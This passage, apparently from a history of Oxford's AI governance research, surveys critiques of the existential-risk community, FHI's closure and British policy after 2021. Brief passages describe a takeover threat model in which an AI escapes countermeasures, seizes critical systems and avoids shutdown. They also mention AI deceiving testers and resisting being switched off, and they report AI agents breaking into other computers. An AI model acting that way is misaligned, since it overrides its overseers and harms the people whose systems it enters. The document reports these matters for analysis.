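The proposals were received most warmly by people close to those who made them. Stix and Maas build on Prunkl and Whittlestone and thank both for comments. Maas, like Prunkl, had been a GovAI affiliate, so their agreement with each other and with Dafoe is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone in the other community.

Some critics reached a similar position. Jecker and colleagues conclude by calling for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. But institutions changed slowly. Roytburg and Miller observe that even a conference founded to unite safety and ethics tended to sort submissions into different tracks. They propose shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists manipulation and treats groups fairly.

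Häggström is less hopeful that better communication will help, because he thinks the two sides disagree about a fact, namely whether existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom he describes as an AI ethicist, has dismissed it as a "ghost story". He writes that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the money on something else, but if she is wrong, efforts to silence AI safety researchers are misguided.

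He also found the hostility more one-sided than he had expected. In his reading, calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers mostly object to being told to stop. He admits that he sympathizes more with the safety side. He also claims that the ethicists he criticizes rarely give good reasons for dismissing the risk. This is harder to accept of sceptics in general, since Thorstad, for one, has argued in detail against explosive growth.

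Kaspersen and Wallach see a lasting conflict for a different reason. In their view, even people who agreed on every probability would have to choose between certain gains for people alive now and uncertain gains for future generations. They want an open discussion of who decides and who makes the sacrifice. Shared projects make that choice less frequent but can't eliminate it. A regulator with ten inspectors may still have to choose between sending them to a welfare office with faulty software and sending them to a company whose AI agents have just broken into someone else's computers.

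## Studies and critiques of the community behind the research

From 2021 on, several scholars turned their attention from arguments about extreme risks to the people making them. They asked who pays these researchers, how the community recruits, what it accepts as evidence and where its aims come from. Most of this work is about Bostrom, effective altruism or technical AI safety. It rarely covers Dafoe's program, so its findings about the wider community may not apply to the people who wrote about export controls and strategic assets.

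### A critique from inside FHI

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their own field at length in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They agree that human extinction deserves study but object to the field's dominant framework, the *techno-utopian approach*, which they describe as a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that we should produce as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. Anyone who holds all three beliefs will think that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, and that securing it matters more than almost anything else.

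They closely read the field's best-known texts, mainly by Bostrom and Toby Ord, and compare them with research on disasters. They admit that few texts contain every element of the approach. Defenders of any one author can therefore reply, as some did, that he never accepted all of it.

Cremer and Kemp's best example of a moral view in a seemingly technical term is Bostrom's definition of existential risk. He counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, if people lived in peace and equality for the next billion years but invented very little, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as they would if a nuclear war killed everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find that odd.

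Cremer and Kemp are probably right that the community's view of the far future is unrepresentative, but they have little direct evidence. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of them men. Neither survey measured what the public wants from the far future. Cremer and Kemp call for research on that question, and they concede that an unrepresentative view may still be true.

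Their objection to the field's risk analysis depends less on values. Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard from people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. A moderate volcanic eruption near vital infrastructure may do more damage than a larger one elsewhere. Writers on existential risk tend instead to ask which single hazard could kill everyone. The critics say a field that works this way "will end up writing science fiction". The approach favours speculative dangers such as AI, because nobody can yet rule out a scenario in which AI kills everyone, whereas the evidence on climate change limits what an author can plausibly claim.

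They also distrust expected values based on tiny probabilities. In their account of Bostrom's calculation, there is a 1 percent chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people could exist in the future, and lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10<sup>20</sup> lives, a hundred billion times a billion. But multiplying the figures they give yields 10<sup>32</sup>, a trillion times more. If a discrepancy that large does not change the conclusion, the conclusion depends little on the numbers.

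Cremer and Kemp share the worry about securitization that Hobson and Corry later developed. They point out that the United States responded to the nuclear threat by letting the president alone order an attack and by greatly expanding official secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. They don't accept that Bostrom's surveillance proposal was only a thought experiment, because he published it in a policy journal with a box of "Policy Implications" and presented it in a TED talk and a magazine essay.

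Cremer and Kemp never name Dafoe's program, but they touch on its members' work in at least two places. They doubt the value of a survey of machine learning researchers, which seems to be the one Dafoe co-wrote, that Ord used to estimate the risk from AI. They also discuss "military-economic adaptationism", a term Dafoe introduced in 2015 for the idea that competition between states selects technologies that bring power. They call this idea more sophisticated than plain technological determinism, but complain that it has the same result, because scholars who accept it tend to dismiss bans.

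That complaint fits Ord better than Dafoe, who considered an international monopoly on dangerous AI and the power to shut projects down in his 2018 agenda. Two years before the criticism, Zwetsloot and Dafoe also addressed some of it with their concept of structural risk, which directs attention to the incentives that produce a danger. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against military weather modification as a case of successful restraint, and it seems to have curtailed research. But states probably found weather control much easier to give up than they would AI, which has far more uses.

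They mainly propose to make the field more democratic by separating the scientific study of extinction from the ethics of what future is worth having, bringing in people with other values, and submitting the field's policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. An assembly is a reasonable way to decide whether a country should accept mass surveillance in exchange for safety, but it is less suited to finding out whether an AI system can deceive its testers. It also represents only people alive now, and a longtermist would regard the neglect of future people as the original problem.

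### Money and independence

Cremer and Kemp also describe who funded the field. By their count, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021. It had given over $14 million to FHI and $55 million to found CSET, where several of GovAI's affiliates worked. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found Kemp's own centre. This part of the critique applies to Dafoe's program, which received most of its money from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from other funders they name.

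A funder can influence research without asking for a particular result. If 40 of 100 researchers think extreme risks from AI should have priority, and a foundation that agrees with them hires ten of the 40, a survey of those ten will show complete agreement, although nobody has changed her mind or hidden her opinion. Outsiders who treat that agreement as ten independent judgments will be misled. Foundations with priorities normally select researchers this way, and that is enough to make a consensus within the funded field weak evidence.

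When the paper came out, Cremer made a more serious charge about fear of losing funding. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They published version 28, after more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Some reviewers said that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or did not dominate the field. According to Cremer, these reviewers also tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars said privately that critics of effective altruism's central figures might no longer get money from its foundations.

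Cremer added that she did not know whether those fears were justified. She wrote that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its merits and improved it, and that others had thanked her in private for saying what they would not. Her account is good evidence that some researchers censored themselves or wanted others to. It can't show that a funder would have punished anyone. Because she did not name the people involved, outsiders can't check their side.

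MacAskill replied in the same discussion that he was pained to hear people had discouraged them, and he offered to help find funding for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The offer has some value, but a scholar deciding whether to criticize a funder may reasonably wonder what will happen after the public exchange ends. Cremer wanted changes that would not depend on one person's goodwill, including more and smaller funding bodies, whistle-blower protection and open grant decisions.

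The Oxford program provides one piece of evidence on the other side. Garfinkel publicly criticized the classic arguments for AI catastrophe in 2020, and a year later he was running GovAI. His case shows that the community tolerated disagreement about reasons, but he had not criticized its donors or their values. Cremer and Kemp were testing whether it would tolerate that kind of criticism, which is harder to accept.

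Researchers outside effective altruism also depend on donors. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Foundation money at least lets researchers avoid relying on the companies they study, though several GovAI affiliates worked at those companies. In the book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) are more critical, describing the dominant approach as aligned with the interests of elites who are themselves adding to existential risk.

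### Rival experts

While Cremer and Kemp criticize one group of experts, the political scientist Hendrik Schopmans, of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, studies several groups as competitors. His 2022 conference paper, "From coded bias to existential threat", examines "expert frames", the ways experts present a problem and so suggest what kind of answer it needs. The title names two of the problems that experts have presented AI as posing. Later scholars have cited the paper for the idea of an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of gender in global AI governance, lists it as a reference.

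Schopmans explains the theory behind this in another work, *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge*. He starts from the view that experts have to turn a phenomenon into something that can be governed before international organizations can address it, and that each group of experts wants its own description to become the authoritative one. Climate experts can at least argue over measurements, but he calls AI a *future object* because much of the dispute concerns systems that do not exist yet. Experts then disagree about what AI is and lack a common language for settling the matter. He expects disagreement to grow as AI becomes politically important, and expects international organizations to act less decisively as a result.

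He illustrates this with the European Commission's work on AI rules, drawing on interviews with experts. The case supports the first half of his argument better than the second. Büthe and colleagues reported lobbying over the definition of AI, which is the kind of conflict he describes, although the parties were protecting interests more than scientific theories. Yet the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 without any agreement among scientists about what AI is, so legislators can apparently write a definition that is good enough for their purpose without such agreement.

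Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, extends the argument into a history. He holds that experts, from computer scientists to civil society groups, helped make AI a subject of global governance, and that their struggle shaped today's institutions. His summaries don't single out Oxford, but the theory fits Dafoe's 2018 agenda well. Dafoe defined a field, named its central problem and told other disciplines where they could help. By Schopmans's standard he only partly succeeded, since Büthe and colleagues used their own definition and Tallberg and colleagues drew on the agenda selectively.

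*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) adds a third group to the contest between "bias" and "extinction". It compares existential-risk advocates and critical AI scholars with *accelerationists*, who think regulation would only obstruct a great advance for civilization. The comparison uses one manifesto-like text for each group, which is enough to show how differently they imagine the future but not to represent disagreements within a group. Such texts also reveal little about researchers who write more cautiously. The study repeats Schopmans's point that experts compete to define the problem, but it also identifies an opponent that the first two groups share. Someone who wants audits of hiring software and someone who wants inspections of data centres both lose if governments decide that all regulation is premature.

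### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Researchers connected with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy have given the most detailed description of how one of these communities works. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single epistemic community. To learn how its social, intellectual and organizational habits sustain it, they examined four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

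They begin with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides that reducing risks from AI is the best use of her career. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that guided her biggest decisions also influences how companies, universities and politicians think about AI.

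At each step the student meets people who share the assumptions of those she met before. On the forum she learns which questions are important, and the career adviser sends her toward jobs working on them. Forecasts make the work seem urgent, and she may win a prize for a good answer to a question the community has chosen. None of this requires deception. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that to evaluate the community's claims, outsiders need to understand how it fuses moral conviction with knowledge.

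The Oxford program took some part in these practices. Dafoe's post on the field's theory of impact won a forum prize, Garfinkel explained his doubts to a careers organization, and the survey of AI experts was a forecasting exercise. But the program also sent articles to *Security Studies* and *International Organization*, where reviewers had no reason to share its assumptions. The student's story is therefore a better account of how someone might have come to the program than of how its members did their research.

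Ahmed and colleagues link the community's rise to prominence partly to the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many longtermist projects in 2022 before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. GovAI had left Oxford in 2021, so this money can't explain anything the Oxford program wrote.

They say that they did not study parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth. Without a comparison, a reader can't tell which habits are peculiar to AI safety and which belong to any young field with its own meetings and jargon. Roytburg and Miller fill part of this gap with co-authorship data, in which ethics authors stay within their own field almost as much as safety authors do.

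Later writers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and disagreed about what to do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads Ahmed and colleagues as warning of a "monoculture", in which a small group relies heavily on trust and reputation while having outsized influence on policy. It proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would have to share their materials, document their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems. The paper offers a remedy but no new evidence about the community. Its code would let outsiders check more of the work, though insiders would still choose the research questions. Compulsory sharing also conflicts with the concern in the malicious use report that some results may be too dangerous to publish.

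Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more weight to what the separation achieved. Researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. For a while, Dafoe's group could publish a hundred-page report without waiting for a journal and still call itself part of Oxford. But being part of Oxford meant that the philosophy faculty controlled its hiring.

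### The eugenics argument

Ahmed and colleagues study how a community reproduces itself, while Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres examine where its goals came from and reach a much harsher conclusion. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* as an account of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement that tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

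TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is a technologically optimistic branch of transhumanism, singularitarianism is the expectation that machine intelligence will abruptly transform the world, cosmism is a hope of spreading intelligence through space, and rationalism here refers to an online community devoted to better reasoning. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* explains that Gebru and Torres coined the term while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the political journalism site.

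Gebru and Torres use a historical and textual method. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes them as pointing to eugenic roots, overlapping communities, and a shared belief that technology will bring either utopia or apocalypse. One of these connections is easy to verify, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive among people who want to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid accountability. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

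Their main targets are the companies and thinkers who promote AGI. FHI is implicated through Bostrom, and a data set by Globaia, based on the article, lists the institute under transhumanism. The label fairly describes FHI's early years, when it worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, and Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But it fits Dafoe's program poorly. The theory of strategic assets, for example, does not depend on any view about human enhancement. The program's work most exposed to the criticism is the chapter on superintelligence that Dafoe wrote with Bostrom and Flynn, because it includes the development of safe superintelligence among its aims.

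Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs as only loosely connected. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, so it comes from one of the groups being criticized, but the question is a good one. The label groups people who are racing to build AGI with others who want governments to forbid it, including Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community. Cremer worked at FHI and rejected much of what Bostrom stood for. If the label covers all of them, it is of little use for predicting what any one of them will do.

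Effective altruists have also complained of guilt by association. Torres criticizes them for disturbing thought experiments, such as weighing one person's torture against a speck of dust in the eyes of countless others, yet academic moral philosophers often use such examples. Gebru and Torres partly answer the complaint. According to Globaia's notes, their article is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. That protects individuals from the accusation of being eugenicists, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher's denial of any such motive doesn't count as evidence against it.

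Even a complete account of where the arguments came from would not show whether they are sound. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which epidemiologists use every day. Gebru and Torres could reply that AGI, unlike correlation, is a goal rather than a tool, and that a goal of producing superior minds retains its original values in a way a formula does not. This distinction is reasonable and gives us a reason to ask AGI's promoters what they mean by "better", but it has no bearing on whether a capable system would resist being switched off.

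The idea of dangerous machines also has other origins. *Contesting AI Safety*, a Tech Policy Press essay that draws on Ahmed and colleagues, goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, more than half a century before anyone spoke of longtermism, Wiener warned that machines might escape the limitations of their designers.

Where a claim comes from matters most when readers have to take it on trust. Readers can check the formulas in the race model themselves, so they don't need to know the politics of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to judge whether the math is right. But Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century rests largely on his judgment, and readers who rely on it ought to know that his colleagues, funders and sources mostly shared his outlook.

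### What the closure of FHI meant

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, the same month Gebru and Torres's article came out. The university gave almost no reasons. It said that it regularly considers how best to organize its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. It also said that FHI had made an important contribution and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue its work. On its farewell page, FHI blamed growing "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy. In these statements, neither the university nor FHI mentioned longtermism, eugenics or Bostrom's reputation.

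Critics found that silence unconvincing because the institute had just been through two bad years. They thought Oxford had finally got rid of an embarrassment. The collapse of FTX had embarrassed effective altruism in November 2022. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1990s email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university investigated and later that year accepted that his apology was sincere. When Andrew Anthony wrote about the closure in the *Observer*, the headline used Torres's phrase for the thinking of FHI and its offshoots, "eugenics on steroids".

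The faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, before Cremer and Kemp's paper, the FTX bankruptcy and the apology, so none of these can have started the conflict. They may have made it easier for the faculty to let the remaining contracts lapse in late 2023, or harder for anyone at Oxford to defend the institute, but no public document establishes this.

Supporters describe the dispute as one between an inventive group and a slow bureaucracy. Sandberg's history and the staff Ough interviewed largely agree, though they were all on FHI's side. The most credible witness may be the former senior member who thought FHI had harmed itself by being uncooperative, since he had no obvious reason to excuse the faculty. If he is right, the closure is weaker evidence of what the faculty thought of FHI's ideas, because a department can fall out with a research group over hiring rules and paperwork without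 having a view on superintelligence.

Research on AI governance continued at Oxford. The Oxford Martin School, which supports research across the university, set up an AI governance initiative co-directed by Robert Trager, Dafoe's co-author on "The Suffragist Peace".

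## How policymakers and their critics have used the ideas since 2021

GovAI left the university two years before Rishi Sunak's government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain had taken up the subject quickly. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a hostile account of the change, notes that the National AI Strategy of September 2021 dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages.

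In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) argues that British officials changed their approach in response to what they saw as a crisis, after companies released powerful generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 and people began to speak of existential threats. This explanation doesn't involve Oxford, and it accounts well for the timing. But officials in a crisis tend to use ideas that have already been developed, so Oxford research could still have supplied some of the content of the new approach.

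### What would count as influence

A regulator might tell AI developers to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GovAI has published papers on safety cases. If the regulator's guidance cites one of them, its drafters at least knew of the work. If the guidance cites none of them but copies a distinctive part, such as GovAI's template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to add much risk, the drafters probably borrowed the concept. If a former GovAI researcher was on the drafting team, she could have introduced the idea, though her colleagues may have overruled her.

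If the guidance only asks developers for evidence of safety, the resemblance does not show that GovAI influenced it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) acknowledges that safety cases are already common in other industries where accidents kill people. GovAI also did this work after it left Oxford, so even a citation would credit the organization that grew out of the Oxford program rather than research the program published at the university.

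### The documents of the Bletchley summit

A few weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, is more cautious and calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and it groups the dangers under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, who is known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. The paper does not represent the reviewers' views or government policy.

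A longer annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), draws on talks with more than 50 experts. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat but added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. If each of these had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. They are probably not independent, since a system able to take over a power grid might also be good at avoiding being switched off, so the chance of all three could be much higher.

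The experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The officials warned that many people predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in AGI. They also doubted that AGI was a useful concept for policy, because a model can be dangerous in one field and still lag behind people in others. Dafoe's 2018 scenario similarly starts with a system that has superhuman ability in a few strategic areas.

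Officials also wrote in the discussion paper, as Dafoe had in 2018, that AI companies underinvest in safety because society bears much of the harm, and that competition could cause a "race to the bottom". But the main text names no one as the source of either point, and economists have long explained pollution in the same way. The annex recommends work on today's risks partly because that work is likely to prepare governments for some later ones, which is close to Dafoe's idea of scalable governance.

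The UK government also described discrimination by AI as "a kind of alignment problem", since developers do not intend it. Dafoe had likewise treated the mislabelled photographs of black people as a safety failure. AI ethics researchers could object to both descriptions because organisations sometimes knowingly accept discrimination. A bank might know that its software rejects more applicants from one district and keep using it because it is profitable. The software would already be doing what the bank wants, so aligning it better with the bank's wishes would not help the applicants.

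The oddest parallel concerns public trust. According to the discussion paper, the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would "permanently deny us and future generations" the benefits of AI. This recalls the permanent technological failure in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. But a British official could easily have written the sentence without reading Bostrom, because a government that wanted an AI industry had its own reasons to worry about distrust.

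Of the discussions at Bletchley, the one about *open access* models, which anyone can download and modify, came closest to the argument of a particular Oxford paper. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries 1 November* (2023) records that such models help research and transparency, but that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. In that paper, as GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* summarizes it, Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, but that one can't assume the same about AI research. A company can fix a software flaw once it knows about it, but it can't fix people's willingness to believe a cloned voice. The two arguments are compatible, but participants didn't need the paper to make theirs, because it follows from how downloads work.

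These parallels are only resemblances, but together they show that by 2023 British officials were comfortable with ideas that Dafoe's group and many researchers at AI companies and other institutes had helped to develop.

### Objections to the summit

Before Britain's AI summit, critics complained about a narrow guest list and a gloomy focus on hypothetical dangers. Gill reported those complaints in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. In *AI Safety Summit*, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, wrote that Britain did not have to fully back the story of frontier risks. He began with people who are already powerless against a computer's decision about their welfare payments or credit scores.

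The background papers only partly deserve this criticism. The discussion paper has sections on bias, jobs and false information, and under "loss of control" it mentions medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed American patients. The annex, however, leaves out today's harms because other publications cover them. Those harms were not at the top of the summit's agenda either. According to the chair's statement from the UK government, participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

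After the summit, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged that Sunak could feel satisfied, although other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead. It also suggested that he would have preferred news about driverless cars and cancer cures to stories of human obsolescence, which, if right, means his message was never only about extreme risk.

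### Advisers in London and Washington

Some journalists looked for influence by examining personnel instead of documents. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) presents an investigation by the group The Citizens into the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government unit at the centre of Britain's AI strategy. It warns that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce and identifies some of its members as followers of effective altruism. Such ties are weak evidence that Dafoe's program influenced the taskforce. A person can support effective altruism because they want to fund malaria prevention, and even a supporter who worries about AI may never have read a GovAI report.

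Fortune (2023) summarized a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that these fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present risks and toward long-term ones. The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some of the groups wanted limits on advanced models.

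In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) later gave a named example as what they call proof of a direct channel of influence. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement does show a channel, but it doesn't show what Katz advised. Heinrich had also co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so Senate leaders had good reason to choose him whether or not Katz worked for him.

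Open Philanthropy was also the Oxford program's largest funder, so one foundation was paying for both research on extreme risks and fellows who could bring such research to legislators. That should concern anyone who wants officials to hear from a range of experts, even if every fellow gave honest advice. But shared funding doesn't make the Washington fellows Oxford's representatives, and GovAI reported that in 2024 it spent comparatively little time with American policymakers.

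GovAI was much more active in Britain and the European Union. Its staff went on secondment to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, and former fellows took jobs at that department, the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Applications for its fellowship rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024. GovAI justifies its work with governments by saying that they must make consequential decisions while short of staff and expertise. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that placing researchers in government is improper, but it doesn't address the complaint that civil rights groups can afford fewer such placements.

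Most outside experts have to rely on consultations, in which a ministry publishes a proposal and invites comments. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey reflect on taking part in consultations in Britain and Canada. They think these give critical scholars a real opportunity to contribute, but that hype and a sense that AI is inevitable come to dominate the surrounding public discussion. Unlike a researcher on secondment, who can raise doubts during drafting, a scholar who answers a consultation comments on a text whose main questions officials have already chosen.

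Powell and McKelvey cite Büthe and colleagues, Gebru and Torres, and a newspaper report on complaints that Canada's consultations favoured business. They cite nothing by Bostrom or Dafoe's group, so they evidently wrote about AI policymaking in both countries without discussing the Oxford work. This counts against accounts in which a few longtermists control all AI policy.

### Frontier AI regulation

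GovAI counts frontier AI regulation, meaning special rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, among its core research areas. GovAI's researchers favour starting with broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", and making the rules more specific under certain conditions. Companies can interpret a broad principle in their own favour, but a detailed testing procedure can be out of date by the time the next model is released.

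The best evidence of the program's influence on policy is the career of Markus Anderljung, who worked for it at Oxford in 2020, was later seconded to the British Cabinet Office, and in 2024 became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act when their models pose systemic risks. A vice-chair has more say than someone who submits comments, but Anderljung was one of several people leading the work, and his position alone doesn't show which provisions came from him.

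GovAI has also worked directly with Britain's AI Security Institute. They published papers on safety cases together, and in November 2024 they held a conference where about 100 people discussed the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul. The connection goes well beyond resemblance, because a government body put its name to the research. GovAI's contributions include the template for showing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. At least for the strongest models, that template has become harder to use since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

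Access did not always lead to legislation. In October 2024, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on Britain's planned bill on frontier AI. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no such bill.

Two prominent uses of extreme-risk language can be traced to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco rather than to Oxford. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center also helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Bostrom's earlier work may have helped to make such warnings familiar.

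Bareis and colleagues also blame the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, for moving existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to believe because they themselves call him an accelerationist. More usefully, they reviewed 81 academic papers and found that writers on existential risk seldom consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. However, they included only peer-reviewed papers in two databases, so their review excluded institute reports such as Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which does discuss those subjects.

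### Verifying what developers claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) starts from the problem that outsiders often can't check an AI company's claims that its system is safe, secure, fair and respectful of privacy. Suppose a company claims that its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. If an independent tester sends it 10,000 such requests and it answers 500, it has refused only 95 percent, and the claim is false. A regulator without access to the model can't run this test and has to rely on the company's word.

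Governments have since moved in this direction. In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government called external checks on models an important way to manage risk and admitted that it had little capacity to carry them out. It also reported proposals that AI developers learn from medicine, aviation and nuclear engineering. The 2020 report may not be the source of these ideas, because an official who borrowed them from an aviation regulator would have reached much the same position.

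The evidence for this idea's influence is limited to resemblance and personal connections. Miles Brundage, the report's first author, worked at OpenAI and was a GovAI affiliate. Even if a ministry cited the report, Oxford would deserve only part of the credit, because OpenAI researchers led the work. The report may have made verification more acceptable to AI companies, since several of their own employees had asked for it. This is plausible, but no document supports it.

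Verification has the broadest appeal of the ideas considered here, though people disagree about what inspectors should test first. The report applies it to fairness and privacy as well as safety, and someone trying to expose a biased hiring tool needs much the same access as someone checking whether a model will help make a weapon.

### Sharing windfall profits

Companies at their present size would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise to share enormous AI profits. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company promises half of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output. If world output is $100 trillion, a company that earns $100 billion owes nothing. One that earns $3 trillion is $2 trillion over the threshold and owes $1 trillion. Signing costs almost nothing today, so the promise is easy to get, but a company that rich might not keep it.

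GovAI said in 2020 that the proposal had inspired the Partnership on AI's Shared Prosperity Initiative. If the Partnership did borrow the concept, that is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance would be. But GovAI benefits from the claim, and the Partnership is not a government.

The 2023 discussion paper raised concerns about both lost jobs and the concentration of market power, but it did not propose that companies share exceptional profits. A finance ministry has reason to be unenthusiastic about that idea, since it can already tax profits and would rather decide how to spend the money than let a company distribute it around the world. The clause makes more sense for people in countries that could never tax the winning company, but they had little part in writing British or American policy. GovAI has continued to study how poorer countries could share in the benefits of AI.

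### The case for accountability first

Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but argue that ideas about AGI and superintelligence distort policy. They argue that once people assume AGI is coming, they focus on how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI society wants and who should build them. In their view, estimates of AGI's probability look scientific but are personal judgments about something without precedent. They also object to calculations in which a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else, because these ignore rights, which nobody is supposed to trade away for a larger benefit.

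They add that this kind of reasoning may overlook slow dangers. Human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which could then find it harder to cooperate with other states, and without cooperation states could fail to stop a catastrophe. They consider this sequence about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but admit that the supposed bias against such complicated paths needs empirical research. Dafoe would probably accept the sequence, since his 2018 list of dangers included both totalitarianism and the failure of cooperation.

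The criticism fits Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's chapter, which takes the arrival of superintelligence as its starting point, but it fits the British documents less well. The annex states that AGI "is not inevitable" and that surveys of experts can suffer from small samples and selection bias. Officials seem to have adopted several of the longtermists' worries, but they never multiply a probability by trillions of future lives in the discussion paper.

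Loi and colleagues also suspect that companies like to talk about extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. Vague warnings cost companies nothing, but SB 1047 would have imposed costly tests and liability on developers in the name of preventing catastrophe. Companies that warn of disaster should therefore be judged by whether they also support binding rules.

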